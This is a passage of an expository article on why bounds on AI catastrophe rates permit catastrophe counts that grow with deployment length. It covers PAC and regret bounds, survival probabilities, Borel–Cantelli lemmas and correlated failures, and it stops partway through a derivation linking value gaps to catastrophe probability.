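# Bounded Catastrophe Rates and Unbounded Catastrophe Counts in Long Deployments

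## Error rates, failure counts and irreversible harm

A catastrophe rate is the share of a system's decisions that end in irreversible harm, while a catastrophe count is the number of such harms over its whole deployment. Most mathematical guarantees for learning systems limit a rate or an average, so the number of harms they permit depends on how long the system runs. An imaginary software assistant that tidies people's files might, once in every million tasks, permanently erase a user's only copy of something. At that constant rate, it would do this once in a million tasks and a thousand times in a billion.

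Widely used AI systems already reach a billion rounds. In July 2025 some 700 million people were sending ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about 18 billion messages a week. At that volume, one failure per million messages would mean 18,000 failures a week. Today's volume is probably higher, since OpenAI claimed more than a billion active users a year later, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers typically evaluate a language model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. In a test of a thousand tasks, the file assistant would almost certainly make no mistakes.

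### Rounds, counts and rates

A round is one decision, query, prediction or action of the deployed system. The horizon, written T, is the number of rounds in the deployment, summed over all copies of the system, so a thousand copies that each do a million tasks have the same horizon as one copy that does a billion. The choice of what to count as a round changes the error rate but not the number of failures, so a rate means little without its unit. For example, if the file assistant issues fifty commands per task, one erasure per million tasks is the same as one per fifty million commands.

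A catastrophe here means a failure that causes irreversible harm of any size, such as the loss of someone's only copy of their family photographs. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) likewise uses the word for "any kind of irreparable harm" and explicitly includes smaller incidents such as a serious medical error or a robotic vehicle crash.

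The catastrophe count N_T is the number of catastrophes in the first T rounds, and the catastrophe rate is N_T / T. The per-round probability p_t is the chance of a catastrophe in round t, given everything that has happened up to then. The survival probability is the chance that N_T is still zero at the horizon. It is the product of the chances of avoiding a catastrophe in each round, given that none has happened yet. Because these chances are conditional, the rounds don't need to be independent.

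p_t can vary from round to round. Jones and colleagues gave a model the same query many times and measured how often it produced a harmful answer. Many queries had a small but non-zero chance of producing one, and the few most dangerous queries often accounted for much of the risk. An average failure rate of one in a million can therefore describe a system that fails one time in a hundred on one task in ten thousand and is harmless on the rest. A developer who expects a million queries has to plan for the one-in-a-million query, which a test of a thousand queries will probably not contain.

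The count also depends on how an evaluator defines failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures in a deployment by multiplying the number of queries by the estimated chance of failure per query. It assumes that queries are independent, though an expected total does not require this. It makes the estimate under three definitions of failure: harmful answers only, harmful answers and failures to refuse, and both of these plus gibberish. N_T includes only irreversible harm, so a total under the widest definition would overstate it, perhaps by a lot.

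Now suppose someone guarantees that the catastrophe rate is at most ε:

N_T / T ≤ ε.

Multiplying both sides by T gives

N_T ≤ εT.

Limiting the catastrophe rate to ε over T rounds is equivalent to limiting the number of catastrophes to εT, but the second form shows how the limit depends on the length of the deployment. If ε is one in a million, the limit over a thousand rounds is 0.001 catastrophes. Since catastrophes come in whole numbers, that means none, provided the guarantee applies to the actual count and not just its average over many possible runs. Over a billion rounds, the same guarantee permits a thousand catastrophes. A limit on the rate can therefore rule out catastrophes while εT is below one, but beyond that point the number it permits grows in proportion to T.

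### From a growing count to a capped one

Guarantees differ in the limits they place on the count as T grows. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with an invented system as an example of each.

| How the count may grow | Rounds in which the example system fails | Count after a million rounds | After a billion | After a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to T | every millionth round | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
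| Without limit, while the rate goes to zero (square root of T) | 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on | 1,000 | 31,622 | 1,000,000 |
| Without limit, while the rate goes to zero (log T) | 10, 100, 1,000 and so on | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Finite on every run, with no common cap | the first K rounds, where K differs from run to run | K, once K rounds have passed | K | K |
| Below one cap for every T | 2, 50 and 7,000 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

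A failure count that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, is called sublinear, and this property is easy to overrate. A system that fails in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has a failure rate that falls towards zero, but it does more damage than a system with a constant failure rate of one in a million over any deployment shorter than a trillion rounds, at which point the two are level. The sublinear system is better only in the long run, and a deployment may well end before then. A cap on the total has the same weakness. A limit of a million catastrophes offers no protection in a deployment of ten thousand rounds, because the system could fail in every round without reaching it.

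Logarithmic growth is slower, with twelve failures in a trillion rounds, but the failures never stop, and their total eventually exceeds any number chosen in advance. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, prove a similar result for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying actions and collecting rewards. They count an episode as a mistake if the program falls short of the best possible result by more than a set margin, and they compare the number of mistakes with regret, here the sum of all the program's shortfalls. For any limit on regret that grows without bound, however slowly, some algorithm stays within the limit on some problem and still makes infinitely many mistakes. In their medical example, regret can be the same for a few severe complications as for many mild side effects, and a treatment program with the best achievable regret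 could keep giving patients the worst available treatment, ever more rarely, for as long as it runs.

In the fourth row's system, chance fixes a number K before the deployment starts: 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on. The system then causes a catastrophe in each of its first K rounds and none afterwards. Every run has a finite total, so the system always stops failing eventually, but this is a much weaker assurance than a guarantee that it will stop by the third catastrophe. About one run in five hundred has more than a thousand catastrophes, and no cap holds for every run. The average total over runs is infinite, because each possible value of K adds exactly one to the sum (2 × ½, 4 × ¼, 8 × ⅛, and so on).

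### Why averages suit errors that later rounds can offset

Limiting an average makes sense when good rounds make up for bad ones. A trading program that loses money on Monday can earn it back on Tuesday, and its owner cares about the balance at the end of the year. Later performance can make up for a recoverable error like this, but not for an irreversible one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

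When a system has a limit to respect in every round, offsetting can hide how often it breaks that limit. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) studies a supervisor program that picks one of several ready-made controllers for a machine and has to keep a safety or comfort cost within a budget. Earlier methods for such problems bounded the signed sum of cost minus budget, in which a round under budget cancels a round over it. If the cost alternates between ε above the budget and ε below it, the signed sum never exceeds ε, however long the run, but the system breaks its limit in half of all rounds. The sum of the excesses alone is εT/2 after T rounds. With ε at 0.1 and a thousand rounds, the signed sum is at most 0.1, while the excesses add up to 50.

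The signed sum may be tolerable for office temperature, since a stuffy morning and a cool afternoon do no lasting harm, but it is useless for a drone's distance from a wall, because keeping clear later does not undo a collision. Pandit and colleagues bound the excesses alone, and on benchmark tasks with a quadrotor drone and a building, their method accumulated six to nine times less excess than the earlier approaches. Their bound still grows roughly as the square root of T, so it sets no fixed cap on the total excess as a deployment gets longer. It also measures the size of the excesses and not their number, so the same total could come from one collision or many small violations.

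Much theory avoids the difficulty by assuming that every error is recoverable. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues note that some work resets the learner to its starting point at regular intervals, and some assumes that the learner can always get from any situation to any other. Other work makes the assumption less obviously, by scoring the learner only on how well it acts in the situation it is already in. They illustrate this with two unmarked doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner that walks through the wrong door earns a perfect score from then on, because nothing it could do there would be any better.

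Paul Christiano's essay *low stakes alignment* defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, and so care only about its average behaviour over periods long enough to gather new data and retrain it. The goal is to keep the total loss over T rounds, compared with a well-behaved system, to no more than about ρk√T, where ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause and k is the number of rounds before retraining catches up. Suppose a million units of value are at stake over a million rounds, and ρ and k are both one. The permitted loss is then around a thousand units, or 0.1% of the total. If a single decision can instead lose all million units, the formula permits a loss of a billion, which is more than the total at stake. The bound is useful in the first case because ρ is small, but irreversible harm makes ρ large.

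Christiano also warns that small errors are not inherently safe. If every big change had to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days, no single decision would be grave, but things could still deteriorate badly if people did not understand what the system was doing. People can offset losses only if they notice them in time.

### Terminal and repeatable catastrophes

The two papers by Plaut and colleagues use "catastrophe" in senses that differ in how many catastrophes a deployment can have. The 2024 paper's examples of irreparable harm include a medical error, after which the hospital goes on treating patients. The 2025 paper also uses "catastrophe" informally for errors that "immediately ruin the entire attempt". A catastrophe is terminal if it ends the deployment, so at most one can occur. It is repeatable if the harm is irreversible but the system carries on and can cause more.

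For terminal catastrophes, the table above is uninformative, and the survival probability is the useful measure. The count is zero or one at every horizon, so every system meets a cap of one, even a system certain to fail in its first round. The rate even goes to zero if the rounds that never took place count as free of catastrophe.

When a catastrophe can happen more than once, the expected count matters as well as the survival probability, because the survival probability describes only the wait for the first one. Two file assistants might each have a 90 per cent chance of getting through the year without an erasure. If the first fails, it erases one person's files. If the second fails, it corrupts a shared storage system and erases a thousand people's files. Both have the same survival probability, but the expected number of people whose files are erased is 0.1 for the first and 100 for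 the second.

### A death in a fleet and a secret that leaks

Whether a catastrophe is terminal or repeatable sometimes depends on how people respond and how quickly. Suppose a self-driving car kills a pedestrian and its operator scraps the car. The death is terminal for that car, but the horizon covers all copies, and the other cars are still on the road, so it is repeatable for the fleet. A guarantee of at most one death per car permits 100,000 deaths in a fleet of 100,000. The operator could make the first death terminal by withdrawing every car, but cars running the same software would keep driving until the withdrawal was complete.

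Deaths per mile is a fair basis for choosing between human and automated drivers as long as the choice doesn't change the mileage. Over the same number of miles, the driver with the lower death rate causes fewer deaths. But if automated cars halve the death rate and cheap rides triple the miles driven, deaths rise by half.

Whether a leaked secret is a repeatable harm depends on how the event is defined. Suppose an assistant reveals a patient's diagnosis to the patient's employer. The harm is irreversible, since a diagnosis can't be changed like a password, but the deployment continues. If the event is the leak of this diagnosis to this employer, it can happen only once, so survival is the right measure, as it is for a terminal catastrophe. If the event is the leak of any patient's diagnosis, it can recur, up to the number of patients on file. That limit is fixed only if no new patients are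 added. If the assistant takes on a new patient every thousand rounds, the limit grows in proportion to T, and the case belongs in the first row of the table.

A falling leak rate can also be misleading, because a diagnosis can leak for the first time only once. An assistant that has already leaked the diagnoses of 900 of its 1,000 patients has few left to leak, so its rate of new leaks will fall even if its behaviour has not changed. To find out whether it has become more careful, an auditor has to divide each month's new leaks by the number of diagnoses that were still secret when the month began.

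## How the length of a deployment changes the expected number of failures

With a one-in-a-million chance of an erasure on each task, the file assistant averages a thousand erasures in a billion tasks, whether they come singly or in clusters. To see why, score each round 1 if it contains a catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't. The catastrophe count N_T is the sum of the scores. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, a rule called linearity of expectation, and the average score in a round is just the chance of a catastrophe in that round. Because p_t depends on what has happened so far, it has to be averaged over all the possible histories. That gives

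E[N_T] = E[p_1] + E[p_2] + … + E[p_T],

where E means the average over possible runs.

The rounds don't have to be independent. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Expectation* (2010), a textbook chapter for computer scientists, gives the example of n diners who collect their hats at random. Each has a 1/n chance of getting his own hat, so on average exactly one diner does, however many diners there are. This holds even though the outcomes affect each other. If everyone but the last diner has his own hat, the last one must too.

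If the chance of a catastrophe is at most ε in every round, the expected number of catastrophes over T rounds is at most εT. This is weaker than the earlier limit, N_T ≤ εT, because it limits only the average over runs, so a single run can go far above it.

### The chance of no failures at all

If the chance of a catastrophe is p in every round, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, the probability of surviving T rounds is (1 − p)^T. The table gives both measures for two values of p.

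| Chance per round | Rounds | Expected count | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 million | 1 | 37% |
| One in a million | 1 billion | 1,000 | about 5 × 10^−435 |
| One in a million | 1 trillion | 1,000,000 | about 10^−434,295 |
| One in a billion | 1 million | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| One in a billion | 1 billion | 1 | 37% |
| One in a billion | 1 trillion | 1,000 | about 5 × 10^−435 |

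For small p, the survival probability depends almost entirely on the product pT, because 1 − p is never more than e^−p and is very close to it, which makes survival close to e^−pT. Making a system a thousand times safer per round and running it a thousand times longer therefore leaves its survival probability about the same. More generally, if events are independent and the expected number of them is m, the chance that none occurs is at most e^−m, a result that a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare calls "Murphy's law." When ten events are expected, the chance that none occurs is less than one in 22,000.

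The average wait for the first catastrophe is 1/p rounds, or a million tasks for the file assistant, but the first erasure often comes sooner. About 10% of such assistants would cause one within 105,000 tasks, half within 693,000, and 63% within a million. To have a 99% chance of getting through a billion tasks without an erasure, the assistant would need a per-round probability of about one in a hundred billion.

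### Risks that fall as the system runs

A system that learns from experience might become safer with every round. Suppose its chance of a catastrophe in round t is 1/t. The expected number of catastrophes in T rounds is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, which is close to ln T + 0.58, where ln is the natural logarithm. This sum grows without limit, even though the chance per round falls toward zero. It is about 14 after a million rounds, 21 after a billion and 28 after a trillion. If the chance is 1/t² instead, it falls faster, reaching one in a million by the thousandth round rather than one in a thousand, and the expected count never passes 1.65, however long the system runs.

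The Borel–Cantelli lemmas connect these totals with what happens in an endless deployment. Under the first lemma, if the chances of a catastrophe in each round add up to a finite number, then with probability 1 only finitely many catastrophes occur. This holds however the rounds depend on each other, because the sum is the expected number of catastrophes, and a positive chance of infinitely many would make it infinite. Under the second lemma, if the chances add up to infinity and the rounds are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many catastrophes occur. So with independent rounds, the 1/t system keeps failing forever and the 1/t² system eventually stops failing. The 1/t² system's count still has no upper limit, because for any n the system has some chance, however small, of failing in all of its first n rounds.

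The second lemma does not hold without independence. The earlier system that fails only in its first K rounds, with K drawn at random, is a counterexample. Its failure probabilities per round sum to infinity, yet every run has a finite number of failures.

The lemma also holds under a weaker condition than independence. *Recurrence and transience of Rademacher series* (2022), a mathematical paper on sums of numbers with random signs, includes a version based on a minimum risk. If the chance of a catastrophe in round t is at least α_t whatever has happened before, and these minimums add up to infinity, then infinitely many catastrophes occur with probability 1. The minimum can fail to hold in some circumstances, as long as the chances of those exceptions have a finite sum. The system that draws K does not meet this condition because its risk drops to zero after round K.

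Whether there is any chance of surviving for ever depends on a slightly different sum, which adds up each round's chance of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. A lemma in *Weak independence of events and the converse of the Borel–Cantelli Lemma* (2020) implies that the chance of surviving for ever is above zero exactly when this sum is finite and none of the conditional chances equals 1. Again, the rounds don't need to be independent. Both formulas above make a catastrophe certain in round 1, so the examples here start at round 2. With a conditional chance of 1/t, the probability of surviving through round T is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × (T−1)/T = 1/T, or one in a million after a million rounds. With 1/t², it falls towards one half but never below it.

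### The argument about nuclear war

People have long applied this reasoning to nuclear war. According to the foreign-policy article *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (The Strategist, 2022), the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow concluded in 1960 that a nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty". Campaigners for abolition compare the risk to tossing a coin, which is very likely to come up heads at least once in ten tosses. The article incorrectly states that a 1% risk every forty years becomes 99% after 8,000 years. The risk over those 200 periods is about 87%, and it takes about 18,000 years to reach 99%.

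The article objects to the coin model because wars, unlike coin tosses, aren't independent. The Cuban missile crisis made war more likely in 1962 but less likely in 1963. This is a good reason to reject the model, but it doesn't show that survival is likely. If the risk each year is at least 0.1% regardless of what happened before, the chance of surviving n years is at most 0.999^n, which goes to zero as n grows, even if the years aren't independent. The chance of surviving indefinitely can stay above zero only if the annual risk falls fast enough.

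In *The Probability of Nuclear War*, Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) modelled the risk of war using a starting annual probability and a yearly reduction. The eventual probability of war stays below 1 if the risk falls by the same factor every year, but it is 1 if the risk doesn't fall or if the annual reduction itself shrinks at a constant rate. For example, a 1% risk that is cut by 20% in the first year, 10% in the second, 5% in the third and so on would level off at about 0.65% a year, so the cumulative probability of war would keep rising towards 1.

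Steadily cutting the annual risk greatly reduces the total risk. The Strategist quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, the designer of the first hydrogen bomb, in which the risk is 1% this year, each later year's risk is 80% of the one before, and the total for all time is 5%. A constant annual risk of 1% gives a total of 63% in a single century. If the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total would stay below 2%, even though the annual risk would never reach zero, a worry the article repeats.

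### Failures that arrive together

Suppose two versions of the file assistant are each used for a million tasks. The first has an independent one-in-a-million chance of erasing a file on each task. The second has a one-in-a-million chance of being released with a fault that makes it erase a file on every task; otherwise it never erases one. The chance of an erasure on any given task is one in a million for both versions, so each has an expected number of erasures of one.

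The first assistant has a 63% chance of causing at least one erasure, and when it does, it causes about 1.6 on average. The second has a one-in-a-million chance of causing any, but if it does, it causes a million. In general, if the probability of failure in each round is ε, the chance of at least one failure over T rounds is 1 − (1 − ε)^T for the first assistant and ε for the second. A longer deployment therefore doesn't change the second assistant's chance of failing, but it increases the number of failures if that assistant does fail.

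The second assistant's expected count is also hard to observe. Someone who watched a thousand such assistants do a million tasks each would almost certainly see no erasures, and might conclude that the expected count was zero. MIT OpenCourseWare describes a similar problem with network message delays that have an infinite average. A hundred measurements might well average less than 10 milliseconds, because the delays that push the average up are too rare to appear.

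These two assistants are extremes, and real systems probably fall between them. Jones and colleagues found that a few dangerous queries often account for much of the risk, so failures will cluster if many users send the same dangerous query. Copies that run the same software also share its bugs, and a bad update can make all of them worse at once.

When nobody knows how the rounds depend on each other, the chance of at least one failure still has to lie between two limits:

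largest single P(failure in round t) ≤ P(at least one failure) ≤ sum of all the P(failure in round t).

The lower limit holds because a run that fails in its riskiest round has at least one failure. The upper limit, called the union bound, holds because every run with at least one failure adds at least 1 to the count, so the chance of such a run can't exceed the average count. The bound is useless when the sum is above 1, since no probability is larger than that, but it is often very good when the sum is small. For example, *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) adds up per-step error limits for a simulated car in this way, and the resulting limit on the chance of any safety violation grows in proportion to the length of the drive.

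An example in the lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare shows how far apart the two limits can be. A nuclear reactor has a thousand possible causes of a meltdown, each with a probability of one in a hundred, so the expected number of causes that occur is ten. The chance of a meltdown is one in a hundred if the causes all occur together or not at all, but a meltdown is almost certain if they are independent. The expected count is the same in both cases, so an engineer can't tell from it alone which case applies.

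The chance of at least one failure is highest when no two failures can happen in the same run, not when failures are independent, because the failures are then spread over as many runs as possible. For example, if an assistant can erase at most one file over a million tasks, and the chance that it does so on any particular task is one in a million, it is certain to erase one during the run.

### When the first catastrophe is the last

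A terminal catastrophe can happen only once, so the union bound is exact and the expected count equals the chance that a catastrophe happens at all, which is one minus the survival probability. The chance of a catastrophe in round t is the chance that the deployment reaches round t, multiplied by the risk once it does. With a risk of one in a million per round and a planned horizon of a billion rounds, these chances add up to just below one, rather than the thousand given by multiplying the risk by the horizon, because nearly all runs end long before the billionth round.

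If the risk is constant, doubling the length of a deployment doubles the expected number of repeatable catastrophes. When a catastrophe is terminal, meaning it ends the deployment, doubling the length squares the probability of survival. A deployment with a 90% chance of surviving each year has an 81% chance of lasting two years and a 35% chance of lasting ten. The harm from a terminal catastrophe also includes the loss of whatever the later rounds would have produced. In the example with a planned billion rounds, the average deployment ends after about a million, a thousandth of the way through.

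To keep the survival probability steady as the number of rounds T grows, the per-round risk has to shrink in proportion to 1/T. If the risk is c/T, the survival probability is close to e^−c for any large T. Plaut and colleagues encountered this threshold in their 2024 paper while trying to prove that a learner that rarely asks for help can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. In the simplest version of their construction, a wrong choice carries a risk of at most L/(2T), where L limits how quickly the danger grows as the learner copies a safe action from less similar situations. With L at 1, even a learner that chose wrongly in every round would have at least about a 61% chance of surviving a long deployment. To make a catastrophe nearly certain, Plaut and colleagues had to let the risk of a wrong choice shrink more slowly than 1/T.

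The average risk per round can be tiny even when a catastrophe is almost certain over the whole deployment. Plaut and colleagues point out that some earlier work on learning algorithms aims for a high geometric mean of the payoffs, which here would be the per-round chances of avoiding catastrophe. This mean is the probability of surviving all T rounds, raised to the power 1/T. If a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving a million rounds, its geometric mean is 99.9993%. A guarantee that the mean approaches 100% as T grows therefore implies that the average risk per round approaches zero, but not that the total risk is small.

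### Many copies at once

A deployment's length, measured in tasks, can grow quickly when many copies run at once. If a file assistant does one task a minute, with a one-in-a-million risk of an erasure on each task, a single copy causes an erasure about every 23 months on average. A thousand copies cause one about every 17 hours, and a million copies cause one a minute. Adding copies increases the total number of tasks, but it doesn't change the risk from each copy or the risk to each user.

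MIT OpenCourseWare also applies the union bound to this situation. If each of 100 reactors has a one-in-10,000 chance of melting down, the chance of at least one meltdown is at most one in 100. This holds even if the reactors share a design flaw. A shared flaw could lower the chance of at least one meltdown towards one in 10,000, but only because the reactors would then melt down together. The expected number of meltdowns is 0.01 either way.

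Running many copies also means that more failures happen before people can react. Suppose a bad update makes the file assistant erase a file in one task in a hundred, and its operator takes an hour to notice and switch it off. A single copy does sixty tasks in that hour and erases 0.6 files on average. If 100,000 copies receive the update together, they do six million tasks and erase about 60,000 files. The operator could reduce the damage by sending the update to a few copies first. Some rounds would then run successively instead of in parallel, so the operator could use early failures to prevent later ones.

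### Why a finite horizon doesn't settle the matter

The Borel–Cantelli lemmas describe endless runs, but every real deployment ends, so the lemmas can make a harmless system sound doomed. If the risk in round t is 0.001/t and the rounds are independent, an endless deployment will have infinitely many catastrophes. Yet the expected count over a billion rounds is only 0.02, and reaching an expected count of one would take about 10^434 rounds, far more than any real deployment will run.

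For a real deployment, the number that matters is εT. Suppose a hospital uses a program to set drug doses, with a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal dose on each prescription. At 500 prescriptions a day, it sets about 1.8 million doses in ten years, so εT is about 0.002. By the union bound, the chance of any fatal dose in that decade is less than one in 500, whether or not the errors are independent, so for this hospital the limit on the rate is nearly as good as a guarantee of no deaths.

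Now suppose 20,000 hospitals use the same program. Over the same ten years it sets 36.5 billion doses, and the expected number of deaths is about 36.5. If the errors are independent, at least one death is almost certain. If they come from a rare shared fault, there may well be no deaths, but the expected number is the same because the fault would kill many more people if it occurred. The program may still be safer than the doctors it replaces, but its seller can't promise that it won't kill anyone.

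How small εT has to be also depends on the harm. A hospital may accept a one-in-500 chance of a single death over ten years, but the same chance of releasing a dangerous virus from a laboratory would be unacceptable. Testing may not determine ε precisely, and T is often unknown at the start, because a program that works well attracts more users. If the dosing program spreads unchanged from one hospital to 20,000, εT rises from 0.002 to 36.5. A developer who doesn't know how long a deployment will run can still limit the total risk by fixing it in advance and allowing each round a shrinking share of it, instead of keeping ε constant.

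## What PAC bounds and regret bounds promise

The limit εT is only as reliable as the evidence for ε, and learning theory can provide an ε without testing the finished system. Suppose the maker of the file assistant adds a filter that labels each command as harmless or destructive before the assistant runs it. The maker trains the filter on correctly labeled past commands, then freezes and ships it. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound limits how often the frozen filter will mislabel new commands.

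### What ε and δ measure

Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022), in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*, describe the standard setting. A learning algorithm receives n independent cases from one unknown distribution, along with their correct labels. It outputs a rule, and the rule's error is the chance that it mislabels a fresh case from the same distribution. The guarantee is

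P(error ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability P is over the possible training samples.

ε limits the share of future commands that the filter gets wrong, and δ limits the chance of an unlucky training sample. If a thousand companies each trained a filter with δ at 0.05, up to fifty on average could end up with filters whose error is above ε, and the guarantee does not limit how large their errors are. A company draws its training sample only once, but an unlucky sample affects every command for as long as the filter is in use.

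The expected number of errors follows from these two cases. With a lucky sample, the filter makes at most εT errors on average over T commands. With an unlucky one it makes at most T, since it can be wrong only once per command. The unlucky case has a probability of at most δ, so

E[number of errors] ≤ εT + δT = (ε + δ)T.

This holds only if each new command comes from the same distribution as the training commands and doesn't depend on which commands were in the training sample. The new commands may depend on each other. The limit covers errors of every kind, including blocking harmless commands. It limits catastrophes only if every catastrophe requires a filter error.

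A small ε does little to limit the expected number of errors unless δ is also small. With ε at one in a million, δ at 5% and a million commands, the bound on the expected number is 50,001 errors, one from ε and 50,000 from δ. Most companies would see about one error or fewer, but the guarantee doesn't rule out a million errors at one company in twenty.

### Training data that grow with the deployment

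The number of training cases required for a PAC bound depends on how flexible the candidate rules are. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, the rules that label a drug dose harmful if it is above some limit have a VC dimension of one. They can label any single dose either way, depending on the limit, but no such rule can label the smaller of two doses harmful and the larger one safe. The class of rules that add up nine measurements with adjustable weights and compare the total with an adjustable cutoff has a VC dimension of ten.

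Theorists call a problem realizable if some rule in the class labels every case correctly. For realizable problems, Aden-Ali and colleagues give the best possible guarantee as an error of order d/n + (1/n) log(1/δ). To reach an error of ε, n therefore has to be of order

(d + log 1/δ) / ε.

To hold the expected number of errors near one, the maker needs ε + δ to be about 1/T. Setting both to 1/(2T) makes n about 2T(d + ln 2T), up to a constant factor. If d is 10 and T is a million, n is 2,000,000 × (10 + 14.5), or about 49 million labelled commands. If T is a billion, n is about 63 billion. In both cases, the maker needs around fifty or sixty labelled commands for every round of the deployment.

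The requirement drops if the maker cares only about the average over training samples. An algorithm that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 has an expected error of at most d/(n + 1) after n training cases, so the expected number of errors over T rounds is at most dT/(n + 1). The maker needs dT − 1 cases to reduce this bound to one, or just under ten million in the example. This is about a fifth of the earlier figure, but it still grows in proportion to T.

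This is because rare cases are hard to learn about. If one type of command is a millionth of all commands, a sample of 100,000 probably won't contain it, and the filter will have to guess unless other commands determine its label. These sample sizes are for the worst distribution, and an easier one may need far fewer cases. But a maker who doesn't know which distribution the users will produce can't count on that.

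An expected count near one can also include a small chance of a large failure. Aden-Ali and colleagues disproved Warmuth's conjecture that the 1994 algorithm always gives the best PAC guarantee as well as the best average. In a simplified version of their counterexample, the algorithm learns from n of 2n equally likely cases. On at least one training sample in 2n + 1, it produces a rule that is wrong half the time. If n is a million, about one training run in two million yields such a rule, which would make 500,000 errors in a million rounds. This possibility adds only 0.25 to the expected count. Similarly, the file assistant has a tiny chance of shipping with a fault that erases a file on every task.

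### A model that keeps learning

The maker could instead let the filter keep learning in use, if someone tells it the correct label after every command. The 1994 error bound applies here too, and its proof is short enough to sketch, following *When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017).

The algorithm considers the n labelled cases together with the new one, n + 1 in all. It lists every way the rules in the class can label these cases, and links two labellings if they differ on exactly one case. The known labels then leave either one possible labelling, which settles the prediction, or two linked ones. For each link, the algorithm decides in advance which of the two labellings to choose. In a class with VC dimension d, it can make these choices so that each labelling is rejected on at most d of its links. Whichever labelling is true, the algorithm would therefore mislabel at most d of the n + 1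 cases if each in turn were the one with the unknown label. Since the cases are random, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance of an error is at most d/(n + 1).

In round t the filter has seen t − 1 labelled commands, so its chance of an error is at most d/t. Adding up the rounds gives

E[number of errors] ≤ d(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) ≈ d ln T + 0.58d.

The bound d/t is above 1 in the first few rounds, but a filter can't make more than one error per round, so we cap the bound at 1. With that cap and d = 10, the table compares the filter that keeps learning with a frozen one.

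| Rounds | Labelled cases needed in advance to hold a frozen filter to one expected error | Limit on expected errors if the filter starts from nothing and keeps learning | Limit on the error rate over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 56 | 5.6% |
| 1 million | 10 million | 125 | about 1 in 8,000 |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 194 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 263 | about 1 in 4 billion |

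The rate goes to zero, but each thousandfold increase in length adds another 69 errors to the limit.

A simpler method, picking any rule that fits all the data so far, has a weaker error bound, with an extra factor of log(n/d). Summed over T rounds, the bound grows roughly as (d/2)(ln(T/d))², which is about 660 after a million rounds with d = 10, again ignoring a constant. According to *Adversarial Online Classification with a Preview* (2026), the 1994 algorithm avoids the extra factor because its predictions don't have to match any single rule in the class.

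The growth in the bound can reflect real errors. Suppose a program has to learn the highest safe dose of a drug, and it approves any dose below the lowest one that has harmed a patient so far. Doctors request doses spread evenly over a range, and the highest safe dose is in the middle of that range. The program harms a patient whenever a request falls between the highest safe dose and the lowest dose known to be harmful. Each harm narrows this gap without closing it. The chance of harm on the t-th request is close to 1/t, so the program harms about 14 patients in a million requests and 21 in a billion.

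A more cautious program would approve only doses no higher than the highest one already shown to be safe. It would make about as many errors, but all of them would be refusals of safe doses, and someone would have to tell it afterwards that those doses were safe. Both programs have the same error bound, although only the less cautious one harms anyone.

PAC bounds depend on the cases arriving at random. If the cases can arrive in the worst possible order, whether a class of hypotheses can be learned depends on its Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure than the VC dimension.

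### Counting bad decisions in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner's decisions affect what it faces next, whereas the filter's decisions don't affect which command comes next. Kakade (2003) points out in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning also has no sharp boundary between training and use. PAC bounds in this field therefore count the steps at which the learner is not near-optimal. Kakade calls a learner near-optimal at a step if the value it can expect from then on, over some planning horizon, is within ε of the best possible value from that point. He proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps at which his algorithm is not near-optimal stays below a limit that depends on the size of the problem and on ε and δ, but not on how long the algorithm runs.

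A PAC bound caps the number of steps with a shortfall above ε, not the total number of failures. It also measures the shortfall only from the situations the learner reaches, as in the example of the two doors, so wiping a whole disk may count as a single bad step.

The way the algorithm learns is even worse when harm is irreversible. It treats a situation as known only after trying every available action there a set number of times, and until then it picks the action it has tried least. It plans as if unknown situations gave the highest possible reward. A file assistant that worked this way would run the disk-wiping command many times in each kind of situation it visited often enough.

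Shortfalls smaller than ε also matter, because they can continue forever. Dann and colleagues observe that a learner can satisfy a PAC bound and still fall short by more than ε/2 in every episode (one complete attempt at a task). Many PAC algorithms do this by design, since they stop learning once they find a policy within ε of the best.

### From a value gap to a chance of catastrophe

To convert a shortfall into catastrophes, let C be the value that a catastrophe destroys. If a policy matches the best one except for an extra probability p of a catastrophe in each episode, its shortfall is pC. A shortfall of at most ε therefore allows

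p ≤ ε / C,

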